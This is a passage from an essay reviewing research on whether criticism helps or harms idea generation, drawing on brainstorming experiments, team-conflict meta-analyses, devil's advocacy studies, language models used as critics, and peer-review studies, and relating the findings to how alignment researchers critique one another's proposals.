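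The experiment also tested the effect of telling groups they could criticise, which is very different from exposing them to harsh criticism. Nemeth and colleagues did not report how much criticism the groups exchanged, and those free to criticise may have done so rarely and kindly. They suggest that the instruction may even have reduced people's fear of judgement, because a critic who is following the rules is not insulting anyone. An author who gets a hostile comment from a stranger has no such reassurance. The ELK contest was closer to the experiment, because ARC told entrants in advance that it would try to break their proposals.

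Nemeth and colleagues instead preferred the explanation that hearing a competing view makes people consider a problem from more angles. They meant real disagreement, and did not expect the same benefit from a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against a proposal.

### Critics on the same side

*Cooperative Criticism* (Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta, 2021) reports a field experiment with 100 brainstorming sessions that tested whether criticism could help creativity. The participants had a stake in the outcome because they were discussing MIT's controversial plans to redevelop part of Kendall Square, near its campus.

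Facilitators told about half the groups to avoid criticising, and the rest to feel free to criticise one another's ideas as they listed them. According to MIT Sloan's *Does criticism help or hinder creativity in brainstorming?* (2020), they also told half the groups that the planning committee would see every idea, which made the session cooperative. The other groups had to choose their best ideas to be emphasised over the rest, so members were competing to have theirs chosen.

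Walsh reports in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* that in cooperative sessions, groups that could criticise produced 16% more ideas than groups that could not, and outside judges rated the ideas 17% more creative. In competitive sessions, groups that could criticise produced 16% fewer ideas, which the judges rated 23% less creative. The cooperative sessions used instructions much like those of Nemeth and colleagues and produced a similar result, this time with people who cared about the problem.

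The field result may have arisen because people criticised more constructively when they were cooperating. The researchers therefore ran a laboratory study of a union-company negotiation in which every participant received the same criticism. The criticism still helped when two union members worked together, but did harm when a union member worked with a manager. The same criticism can thus have opposite effects, depending on whether the listener thinks the speaker shares their goal. The laboratory result also makes it less likely that the field result came only from the extra task of choosing the best ideas, because the rivalry in the laboratory came from the participants' roles.

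Nearly all alignment researchers want AI to be safe, and Demski thinks of the builder and the breaker as partners. But researchers also compete for funding, prizes and readers' attention, and some believe that a rival approach is taking talented people away from the work that matters. When Soares reviewed other groups' research plans, he was arguing about what the field should work on, so readers could reasonably see the review as both help and competition. Their reaction may depend more on which they notice than on how politely the critic writes.

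The target of the criticism also matters. *Conflict and creativity in groups* (2009) compared groups where negative comments targeted an idea, groups where they targeted the person who suggested it, and groups without negative comments. Creativity and satisfaction were both highest when the comments targeted the idea. Both kinds of negative comment led other members to make more of their own, which suggests that a first hostile reply can lead to more throughout a thread.

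Habryka heard the complaint that LessWrong commenters attack minor points and imply the author is stupid. This complaint combines criticism of an idea, which did no harm in this experiment, with criticism of a person. Authors sometimes confuse the two. Someone who has worked on a research agenda for years may take an attack on it as an attack on their judgement, even if the critic didn't intend one.

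### Disagreement in working teams

Laboratory groups usually meet once, but some researchers have studied working teams, asking members how much they disagree and comparing the answers with how innovative the team is. They distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is friction between people. In *When Too Little or Too Much Hurts*, De Dreu (2006) found that work teams were most innovative with a moderate amount of task conflict, and less so with little or a lot. In his second study, he found no such pattern for relationship conflict and attributed the benefit of task conflict to people solving problems together. Moderate task conflict also made teams less likely to meet their short-term goals.

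*Task conflict and team creativity* (2010), a study of 71 information technology project teams in greater China, found a similar curve, which was strongest in the early phase of a project. Team members rated how often they disagreed about the work, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and managers rated the team's creativity. Creativity rose with conflict up to a score of 2.8 and then fell, according to *Task conflict and team creativity* (2012), a summary by the business school of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. This suggests that teams are more creative when they disagree moderately about early ideas than when they avoid all disagreement or argue constantly.

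*We've got creative differences* (2014), a study of 55 design teams, found that task conflict was associated with more creativity only when members also felt safe taking part. But teams with little safety and little conflict could apparently still come up with original solutions if they had one independent, disagreeable and creative member.

These studies cannot show that conflict causes creativity, because a team with several promising ideas has more to disagree about, and a team whose project is failing may start to quarrel. Estimates of the correlation between task conflict and team performance have also changed as more studies have appeared. A 2003 meta-analysis of 25 samples found a correlation of −0.23, and a 2012 meta-analysis of 95 samples found −0.01. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) found −0.09 across 211 samples, with a 95% confidence interval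 from −0.14 to −0.04.

That average combines several kinds of performance and covers very different situations. For innovativeness alone, *The paradox of team conflict revisited* reports a correlation of 0.05 with task conflict (disagreement about the work), from 35 samples. The confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.14) includes zero, so on average there is no detectable relationship. For relationship conflict (friction between people), the correlation is −0.24, from 29 samples, with an interval from −0.34 to −0.15, so teams with more of this friction tend to be less innovative.

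This result rules out the simple claim that more argument makes a team more inventive. It does not refute De Dreu's curve, because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and it may be close to zero if innovation rises with conflict and then falls.

Task conflict and relationship conflict are hard to separate in practice. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict was associated with worse performance in samples where it was more closely tied to relationship conflict. They also found more favourable results when researchers used a questionnaire about debates and discussions rather than one about conflicts and disagreements. People may therefore disagree about whether conflict helps partly because they understand the word differently, and the same may be true of "adversarial".

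### How far the results apply to alignment

In nearly all of the experiments, the participants were students working on a problem they could understand at once, such as how to reduce traffic. Far fewer people can suggest a new way to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, and explaining such an idea may take a week. Critics of AI safety ideas also more often have to imagine how an idea would work on a machine that nobody has built.

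The sessions lasted between 12 and 20 minutes, so nobody had time to develop an idea or give up on one. Counting the ideas at the end also cannot reveal false rejection, because rejected ideas are still counted. The experiments therefore mainly measure how criticism affects the number of ideas people propose.

The experiments with students probably also underestimate how much criticism deters people from contributing. The students had agreed to stay until the end and would not have to face their critics again, whereas a forum user who dislikes the first few replies can stop posting for years. On the other hand, a researcher who cares about a problem has much more reason than a student to put up with criticism. The field experiment at MIT and the studies of working teams come closer to real research, but the teams' members were employees who could not easily leave when they disagreed.

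Nearly all of this research also measured success by counting ideas or averaging their quality. However, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) point out in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most organisations want a few great ideas. The same is true of alignment research, where one working method would be worth more than any number of interesting failures.

The groups studied by Nemeth and colleagues produced roughly 21 ideas when told not to criticise and 23 when told to debate. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 21 ideas will be on average 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 23 will be 1.93 above it, so the extra ideas would hardly have improved the best one. Even the fall from 47 ideas to 26 among students with an audience would lower the expected best only from about 2.2 to 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, if the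 missing ideas were a random sample.

The ideas people withhold may not be a random sample. People who expect judgement might hold back their strangest ideas first, and those probably include both the worst and the best. If caution narrowed the spread of quality by a tenth, with the number of ideas unchanged, the expected best of 47 would also fall to about 2.0. A group working under a rule about criticism could therefore produce as many ideas as before but lose its best one, and most of these experiments would not have detected the loss.

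Girotra and colleagues compared teams that worked together throughout with "hybrid" groups, whose members first worked alone and then met. Knowledge at Wharton's *How group dynamics may be killing innovation* reports that the hybrid groups had more ideas and better ones, and that their best idea was also better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes an earlier version of the research, which reached the opposite conclusion about the best ideas and reported that teams significantly outperformed hybrid groups given the same amount of time. Because the result reversed between versions, it is not a firm basis for deciding how to organise research, though the later version agrees with what Diehl and Stroebe recommended after finding that taking turns greatly hindered idea generation. The study did not vary criticism, so it supports letting people think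 alone first but doesn't show how severe the discussion should be afterwards.

A great idea is also of little use to a group that cannot recognise it. *A Systems Model of Ideation* (Ahn, 2022) reviews several studies in which neither groups nor people working alone could pick out the best ideas better than chance. In the study by Girotra and colleagues, the hybrid groups' judgements agreed very weakly with those of independent raters, and the teams' judgements did not agree with them at all. In Ahn's own experiment, however, participants who worked alone and then talked with a group chose ideas that were more useful than the ones they passed over, while participants who never met a group did not.

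Alignment researchers know far more about their subject than these participants did about theirs, and they can spend weeks on one proposal. They may well be better at telling good ideas from bad, which harsh criticism requires.

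## Experiments with assigned critics, human and machine

A group can assign someone to criticize its ideas instead of waiting for somebody to disagree. Management researchers have spent decades comparing ways to do this, mostly in groups that had to recommend a strategy for a company. More recently, computer scientists have assigned the role of critic to language models.

### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

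Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared three procedures in a laboratory experiment. In devil's advocacy, half of the group attacks the other half's plan:

1. One half writes a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it.
2. The other half looks for everything wrong with the recommendation and its assumptions.
3. The first half revises the plan to meet the objections.
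4. The two halves repeat this until both can accept the plan.

Dialectical inquiry begins the same way, but the second half has to produce a plan of its own:

1. One half writes a recommendation and lists its assumptions.
2. The other half adopts opposing assumptions and builds a counter-plan on them.
3. The two halves debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep.
4. Together they write a plan based on those assumptions.

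In a consensus discussion, nobody has a special role. Members say what they think and keep talking until they find a plan everyone can accept.

The management researcher Richard Cosier considered the counter-plan the basic difference between the first two procedures, and thought that groups might get the same benefits without it. A devil's advocate doesn't need to know a better plan to point out that the current one will fail, and neither does a breaker in ARC's game.

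Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that both kinds of assigned conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the group's decision.

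Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's recommendations with those of its own members. Groups that used either form of conflict did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This suggests that the advantage over consensus did not come just from having capable members.

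It is much less clear which form of conflict works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result, but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with a business game, one with students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left companies in the best long-term position, and its participants were the most satisfied.

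Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that devil's advocacy did better than the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a single unchallenged recommendation, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, describes both techniques as improvements on the expert approach.

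In the 1986 procedure, the devil's advocates kept working with the planners until both sides accepted a revised plan. The results therefore support using critics who help revise a proposal, but provide little evidence about critics who reject one and move on. The researchers judged the plans on paper, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

### Role-play and authentic dissent

A textbook published by Macmillan advises group leaders to encourage both methods, even when the critics do not believe what they argue. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who also tested the effect of telling groups to debate, doubted that insincere criticism would work. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two experiments on the question, both published in 2001.

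In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for the victim in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that ended at "over $525,000". All of them initially favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had written in advance every message that a participant received from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third agreed too in some groups and argued for high compensation in others. Some participants believed that this was the third person's real opinion, while others, who read identical arguments, knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

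Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many were the participant's own rather than paraphrases of what others had written, and noted which side each thought supported. People who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their initial position, and the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

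In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the dissenter's comments from a script. The experiment compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned arguments, and one known to believe them. The outcome measure was the solutions participants produced when each was then asked to list as many as possible.

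Participants who faced the authentic dissenter listed more solutions, and more creative ones, than participants in any other condition. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed the arguments. A person known to hold an opinion had less effect if they defended it in the same words but at the experimenter's request. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with a person who is pretending. People may not take a role-player's challenge seriously because they can't win the role-player over.

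The scripts ensured that only the critic's perceived sincerity varied. In an ordinary group, a sincere critic and an assigned one would raise different objections, and an assigned critic might raise some that nobody else would think of. This may partly explain why devil's advocacy helped in the 1986 experiment but not in Nemeth's. Schweiger's advocates wrote their own objections, and the planners had to revise the plan in response.

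Other research supports the value of real disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave each member of a group some of the facts about several options, so that the group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same inferior option hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started with different preferences found it significantly more often, even when nobody's first choice was right, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. So a critic who is wrong can still improve a group's decision, as long as the group keeps discussing the problem.

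Telling people to criticise may not produce much real disagreement. In *The "Rules" of Brainstorming*, Feinberg and Nemeth (2008) told some groups to criticise and others not to, and found no significant difference in the number or creativity of the groups' ideas.

### What the results mean for a breaker

Breakers are assigned critics too. Researchers who take turns as builder and breaker know that the breaker looks for failures because that is the job, whatever their own opinion of the proposal. If Nemeth's results apply, the builder may respond mainly by thinking of more reasons the proposal is right. Choosing a breaker who really doubts the proposal would not solve this, since the devil's advocate who believed the arguments was no more effective than the other devil's advocates.

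The comparison is weak because a breaker has to describe a specific case in which training could produce a model that gives a clearly wrong answer, not just argue the other side. If the case is sound, it defeats the proposal whether or not the breaker believes the proposal is bad. By contrast, people can reasonably disagree about how much to pay an accident victim, and no single argument settles it. Nemeth's participants could also ignore the dissenter, while a builder has to answer the counterexample or find another strategy.

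Bolstering is more likely when the two sides disagree about whether a counterexample is plausible, because the builder can then defend the proposal by dismissing the case as far-fetched. ARC's rule that the builder must find a contradiction in the story makes that harder.

A sincere objection isn't necessarily useful. Soares sincerely believed that other alignment researchers were neglecting the main difficulty, but Christiano found his objection to ELK too vague to learn from. Experimenters could test directly whether a critic's perceived sincerity matters by giving many builders the same counterexample. They would tell half the builders that an assigned breaker wrote it, and the other half that it came from someone who thinks the approach is hopeless. They could then count how many builders in each group repaired the proposal and how many found a new one.

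### Language models as critics in human groups

A language model can take over a role that people find unpleasant. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that human devil's advocates often argue weakly for points they do not believe and that their colleagues may come to dislike them. But everyone knows that the model has been told to disagree, which is what made human role-players ineffective in Nemeth's experiments.

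In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sometimes played devil's advocate in 138 online groups of three strangers. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. As in the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, each person had facts the others lacked. Each person's facts also pointed to a different candidate.

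Whenever someone wrote a message, the model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, or arguing for an alternative. The score for arguing rose when people agreed quickly without objections. The model responded only if the highest score was above 70. It was not told which candidate was right.

Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Most groups with the model received both summaries and objections, so the experiment cannot show how much the objections contributed. Groups with the model were also much more likely to reach a unanimous vote of any kind, so some of the improvement may have come from helping people to agree,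 which is the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) reports a less encouraging result from an earlier experiment, in which 281 groups chose a city to host a sporting event. A facilitator based on GPT-4o got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed how often groups made the right choice.

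A machine critic may matter most to people who already disagree but hesitate to say so. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said the model's objections made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior participant thought the model was not worth the extra mental effort if the decision would be the same either way.

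These groups chose between options that somebody else had provided. Han and Martelaro came closer to studying the criticism of early ideas. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. The students sketched ideas for 20 to 30 minutes. One third then reviewed their own work. Another third read prompts to consider how different people might object. The rest received eight objections in two rounds from an AI critic, which worked from similar instructions and used a deliberately hostile tone. All the students then revised their proposals.

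| Average per student | Reviewed own work | Written prompts | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas in the first draft | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.67 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas deleted | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Students with the written prompts added significantly fewer ideas than those who reviewed their own work. One of them described wondering whether the people affected would approve of each new idea: "Then that question brought all those ideas down." Diehl and Stroebe measured a similar deterrent effect when students expected an audience, but here the students had to imagine the critics' objections themselves.

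The AI critic's objections were specific enough to act on. After it warned that residents might feel ignored if the site automatically merged duplicate reports, one student changed the design to add each person's name to the existing report. Another student deleted two features after the critic suggested that rewarding active users could turn the site into a popularity contest. Students with the AI critic added more ideas than those with written prompts and fewer than those working alone, but neither difference was significant with 15 students in each condition.

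The students could also tell the critic which ideas to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did so, often to protect a plan to use AI. This option is more precise than Elizabeth's label for butterfly ideas because an author can protect one part of a proposal and invite criticism of the rest, though the protected part might be the one that most needs criticism.

Independent judges did not rate the revised designs, and nobody built them. The four deleted ideas may have been bad, or the critic may have led the students to reject good ones.

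### Systems that criticise their own ideas

In some AI systems, one or more models propose research ideas and others criticise them. Researchers can run such a system thousands of times with and without its critics, which would be impossible with human researchers.

In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini generate 7,000 ideas on seven topics in AI and language research, including safety. In the simplest version, the model proposed ideas without revising them. In the others, it revised them after criticism, either from itself or from a copy told to act as a specialist in another field, such as physics. The researchers removed near-duplicates and had GPT-4 compare the remaining ideas with ideas that had gone through one round of self-criticism. In the last column below, 50% means that GPT-4 favored neither.

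| Procedure | Ideas left after removing near-duplicates | Share of the 20 best-rated ideas |
|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% | not reported |
| One round of self-criticism | 77% | used for comparison |
| Three critiques at once | 80% | 47% |
| Four rounds, one after another | 86% | 48% |
| One round with a specialist critic | 76% | 54% |
| One round with a specialist author | 81% | 50% |

Criticism made the ideas more varied, but extra critiques from the same model did not raise GPT-4's ratings of them. A critic with a different background raised the ratings slightly. This fits the earlier point that critics who share the same biases add little. The gain in variety may be partly an artefact, because revision tends to add details, which may keep the comparison program from flagging two versions of one idea as duplicates.

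Other studies removed one part of a larger system at a time. In *Deep Ideation* (2025), removing the critic lowered the scores for both novelty and feasibility, apparently because the system no longer had guidance on which changes to make. In *Dynamic Knowledge Exchange and Dual-diversity Review* (2025), removing the discussion between agents lowered the impact score from 4.38 to 4.10. Removing a later vote on whether ideas were novel raised impact slightly, to 4.42, but lowered originality from 4.49 to 4.42. Discussion that helps to shape an idea may be more valuable than a vote on whether to keep it, though removing the vote changed the scores very little.

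Comparisons between whole systems are harder to interpret, because groups of agents differ from single agents in much more than criticism, including how much text they generate and how often they revise it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that a simulated scientific community called VirSci scored 5.24 for novelty, against 4.94 for a system with a single agent. But in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), a single agent produced more novel and more varied ideas, while a group of agents produced better ones.

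### Agreement and the loss of variety

How the agents interact seems to matter more than how many there are. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals written by groups of AI agents. It measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Five experts who compared pairs of sets agreed with the score 87% of the time about which was more varied.

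Groups of agents told to act as junior researchers, with nobody in charge, had a Vendi score (a measure of diversity) of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, or 42% less. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the agents, rated the quality of the experts' proposals higher, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Groups with a senior leader also produced proposals that were very similar to one another. When all the agents had equal standing, senior agents produced more varied ideas than junior ones, so seniority alone did not cause the similarity.

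Adding agents helped little. Going from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat agreement as a sign that an idea is correct, so collaboration and criticism can lead them to drop unconventional ideas too early. This would be a machine version of false rejection. But the experiment didn't test the effect of removing criticism alone. When the researchers split the agents into subgroups, variety recovered partway through the discussion even though strong criticism lasted longer. Pressure to agree may therefore do more harm than criticism itself.

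Ueda and colleagues found that criticism increased variety, while Chen and colleagues found that interaction often reduced it. These results are compatible because the studies used different procedures. Ueda's critics commented on ideas that the model then revised, and the critics did not have to agree with one another. Chen's agents read a shared discussion and had to end with one proposal. Initial variety was highest when each agent wrote down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, much as Diehl and Stroebe recommended for people.

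The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are much weaker than current models. Chen and colleagues found that one newer model, GPT-5.1, produced the same narrow range of ideas under every arrangement they tried. Neither team carried out the proposals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that ideas rated as highly novel have fallen short of their ratings when researchers put them into practice.

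### Ideas that scientists tried

Google's AI co-scientist (2025) is a system of several agents that proposes scientific hypotheses, some of which scientists have tested. One agent generates hypotheses from published research and simulated debates, and another reviews them, sometimes by checking their assumptions one by one. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs. Other agents combine, simplify or extend them, and the system summarises why hypotheses won or lost for use in the next round.

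Google DeepMind (2026) describes the ranking as a tournament that uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two ideas have ratings A and B, the standard formula gives the first a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

An idea rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. A lost comparison lowers an idea's rating but doesn't eliminate it, so one mistaken critic does much less damage than under a worst-case standard. But some idea always ranks first, even if every idea in the tournament is bad.

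The co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory. *Nature* published work on the system in May 2026, alongside work on Robin, another group of agents (Nature Asia, 2026). Robin's suggestions for follow-up studies led to possible new drug targets. Both teams expect human scientists to remain involved.

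The laboratory results are better evidence than a rating from another model, but they cannot show how much the critics contributed. To find that out, scientists would have to compare these hypotheses with ones the same system produced without its critics. To measure false rejection, they would also have to test a random sample of the hypotheses that the tournament ranked low, which for drugs could mean treating cells with them.

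## Studies of peer review and grant selection

Journals and funding agencies have relied on expert critics for decades and keep records of the critics' decisions. In peer review, researchers judge other people's work in or near their own field, either grant proposals or papers submitted for publication. Some studies of peer review assign reviewers at random, and others track what happens to rejected work.

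### Judging proposals

A grant proposal, like a new idea on the Alignment Forum, describes work that nobody has done yet. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that altered a real grant competition at an American medical school to study its reviewers. The school asked for new approaches to diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. It received 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages. The best twelve won $2,500 each and a better chance in a second round, which offered $1 million in research grants.

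The school recruited 142 of its researchers as evaluators, including some who had never published on these diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Authors and evaluators did not know one another's names, and evaluators worked alone. The evaluators disagreed a great deal, and differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Differences in how generous the evaluators were explained 19%.

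Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did, a large gap given that scores typically varied by 1.7 points after accounting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the gap was not due to experts reading worse proposals.

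Boudreau and colleagues found little sign that experts mark down their rivals. Scores fell steadily as a proposal's subject got closer to the evaluator's own, with no sudden drop for direct competitors, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike. The researchers think scores fell because experts notice more faults, while everyone can see a proposal's merits. They also found signs that the closest experts were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. If the school had relied on the closest expert for each proposal, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

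Alignment researchers who know a problem best are therefore likely to be the harshest critics of proposals for solving it, even if they have nothing against the author. The flaws they see may be real, but if they judged a sketch by the number of flaws, they would wrongly reject workable ideas, because they would find many flaws in those too.

Expertise does not always make reviewers harsher. Boudreau and colleagues describe Danielle Li's study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees could see applicants' names and discussed proposals together. Applicants who cited a committee member's work were more likely to win a grant. The committees' decisions on those applicants also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely. So reviewers may judge familiar work more accurately but also be biased in its favour.

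### The penalty for novelty

Boudreau and colleagues also tested whether evaluators marked down new ideas. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of subject keywords in it that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They used only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the school, because they had detailed records on those authors. After adjusting for topic, the author's publications and features such as the number of references, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64).

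The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

Novel proposals scored lower than otherwise similar conventional ones, but the size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without any, the difference was only 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, too small to distinguish from zero. In the scores evaluators gave, then, novel proposals did about as well as the rest. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjusted figure is the right one, because further adjustments generally increased the penalty and their model left little variation unexplained.

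Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of a proposal's true merit, so they could not tell whether evaluators were wrong to score very novel proposals lower. They could not rule out that such proposals have worse prospects on average. The study is therefore good evidence of how experts react to new ideas, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they wrongly reject good proposals.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, suggest that ranking proposals by average score, as agencies typically do, can also put novel ideas at a disadvantage, because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In an invented example, a proposal that two reviewers score 9 and two score 4 averages 6.5, so it loses to one that all four score 7. But Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about conventional ones. In their competition, combining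 the scores differently would have done little for new ideas, because the evaluators tended to agree on giving them lower scores.

### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Those evaluators worked alone, whereas forum readers usually see other people's votes and comments before they write their own. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how reviewers respond to other reviewers' scores, using experiments in two medical research competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Evaluators scored a proposal, saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other experts, and could then change their own.

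Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The scales ran from 1 to 8 in one competition and 1 to 9 in the other. In a small control group that saw no outside scores, nobody changed their scores.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because evaluators who had given a very high score could only see lower or similar ones, and they also had more room to lower their own. When Lane and colleagues used only proposals that had first received a middling score, the changes were −0.63 and +0.56, and the difference in size could easily be chance. The gap widened again, to −0.91 and +0.51, when they compared each evaluator's reactions across several proposals. The experiments leave little doubt that reviewers move towards other people's scores, but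 the evidence that lower scores influence them more than higher ones is weaker.

In the second competition the evaluators also explained their decisions. One lowered a proposal's score from 5 to 3 after seeing other evaluators' scores of 1–3, and wrote that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria, so nobody could tell what had caused any difference they found. Evaluators who saw lower scores wrote more often about the proposal itself, usually about its weaknesses. Those who saw similar or higher scores were more likely to say that they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others.

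The invented scores came without reasons, so any weakness a reviewer noticed after seeing them was already in the proposal. Seeing low scores may have made reviewers more careful, but their extra care went mostly into finding faults. An original idea with both serious weaknesses and great promise would tend to score worse relative to a safe one.

To estimate the practical effect, Lane and colleagues looked at 160 cases where the invented scores happened to match the real reviewers' scores. Evaluators lowered 40 scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. These changes would have replaced four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second. Nobody followed the projects to find out whether the new winners were better.

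On a forum, the first critic may affect the result more than later ones. If a sharp objection or a low vote count prompts other readers to look for faults, ten critical comments contain less independent evidence than they seem to. A research group could avoid the problem by asking everyone to write down a verdict before reading anyone else's.

### What happened to rejected papers

Funders rarely find out how a rejected proposal would have turned out. Rejected papers are easier to follow, because authors often publish them elsewhere. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the journals rejected 946 of them, and 757 of those later appeared in other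 journals. Siler and his colleagues measured a paper's quality by how many times later papers cited it.

On average the journals chose well, since the papers they published received more citations than the ones they rejected. Papers that editors rejected without sending them to reviewers received fewer citations than papers rejected after review. Lower reviewer scores also went with fewer citations, among both accepted and rejected papers.

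But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers in the sample, 12 of them without review. This is only weak evidence of poor judgment. The three journals published about 8% of the manuscripts that eventually appeared anywhere, so a lottery that accepted the same number would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. About 76% of all the rejected manuscripts had not been sent for review, compared with 86% of the top 14.

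This is still a poor result for the journals, which should have done much better than a lottery. If a future top paper had been three times as likely to be accepted as an average one, the chance of missing all 14 would have been about 3%. The journals were good at separating ordinary papers from weak ones but showed no sign of being able to spot the most successful, which is the ability alignment research needs more.

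Bloom (2014), executive editor of the *British Medical Journal*, replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that critics of peer review confuse two jobs. Reviewers assess whether the authors did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions, while editors choose what will interest their readers. The journal's research editors also look for papers that could affect clinical practice, and do not try to predict citations. An editor may therefore have turned down a paper without doubting that it was right. Editors rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them to reviewers, so the rejections are weak evidence of how well expert critics recognise a sound idea.

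Other journals seem to have made few large mistakes. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that previously rejected papers received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journals that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* studied one journal about computer simulation of societies. Papers the journal had rejected averaged about 14 citations if they later came out in another journal, compared with about 34 for the papers it had accepted. The rejected papers varied widely, however, and some received more citations than the average accepted one.

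### Why citations say little about workable ideas

These studies count a rejection as a mistake if the paper later attracts many citations, which is a poor test of whether an idea was workable. An idea must be published before anyone can cite it, and Siler and colleagues found no later publication for 189 of the rejected manuscripts. The problem is larger for proposals. Boudreau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that authors abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the research they had planned. A good project abandoned after a mistaken rejection would leave no citations to reveal the error.

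A journal's decision can also change how often a paper is cited. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* points out that researchers are more likely to read and cite papers in prominent journals. Part of the accepted medical papers' lead may therefore come from the journals that published them. This makes the 14 rejected papers more impressive, but it also makes the journals' average performance look better than it was.

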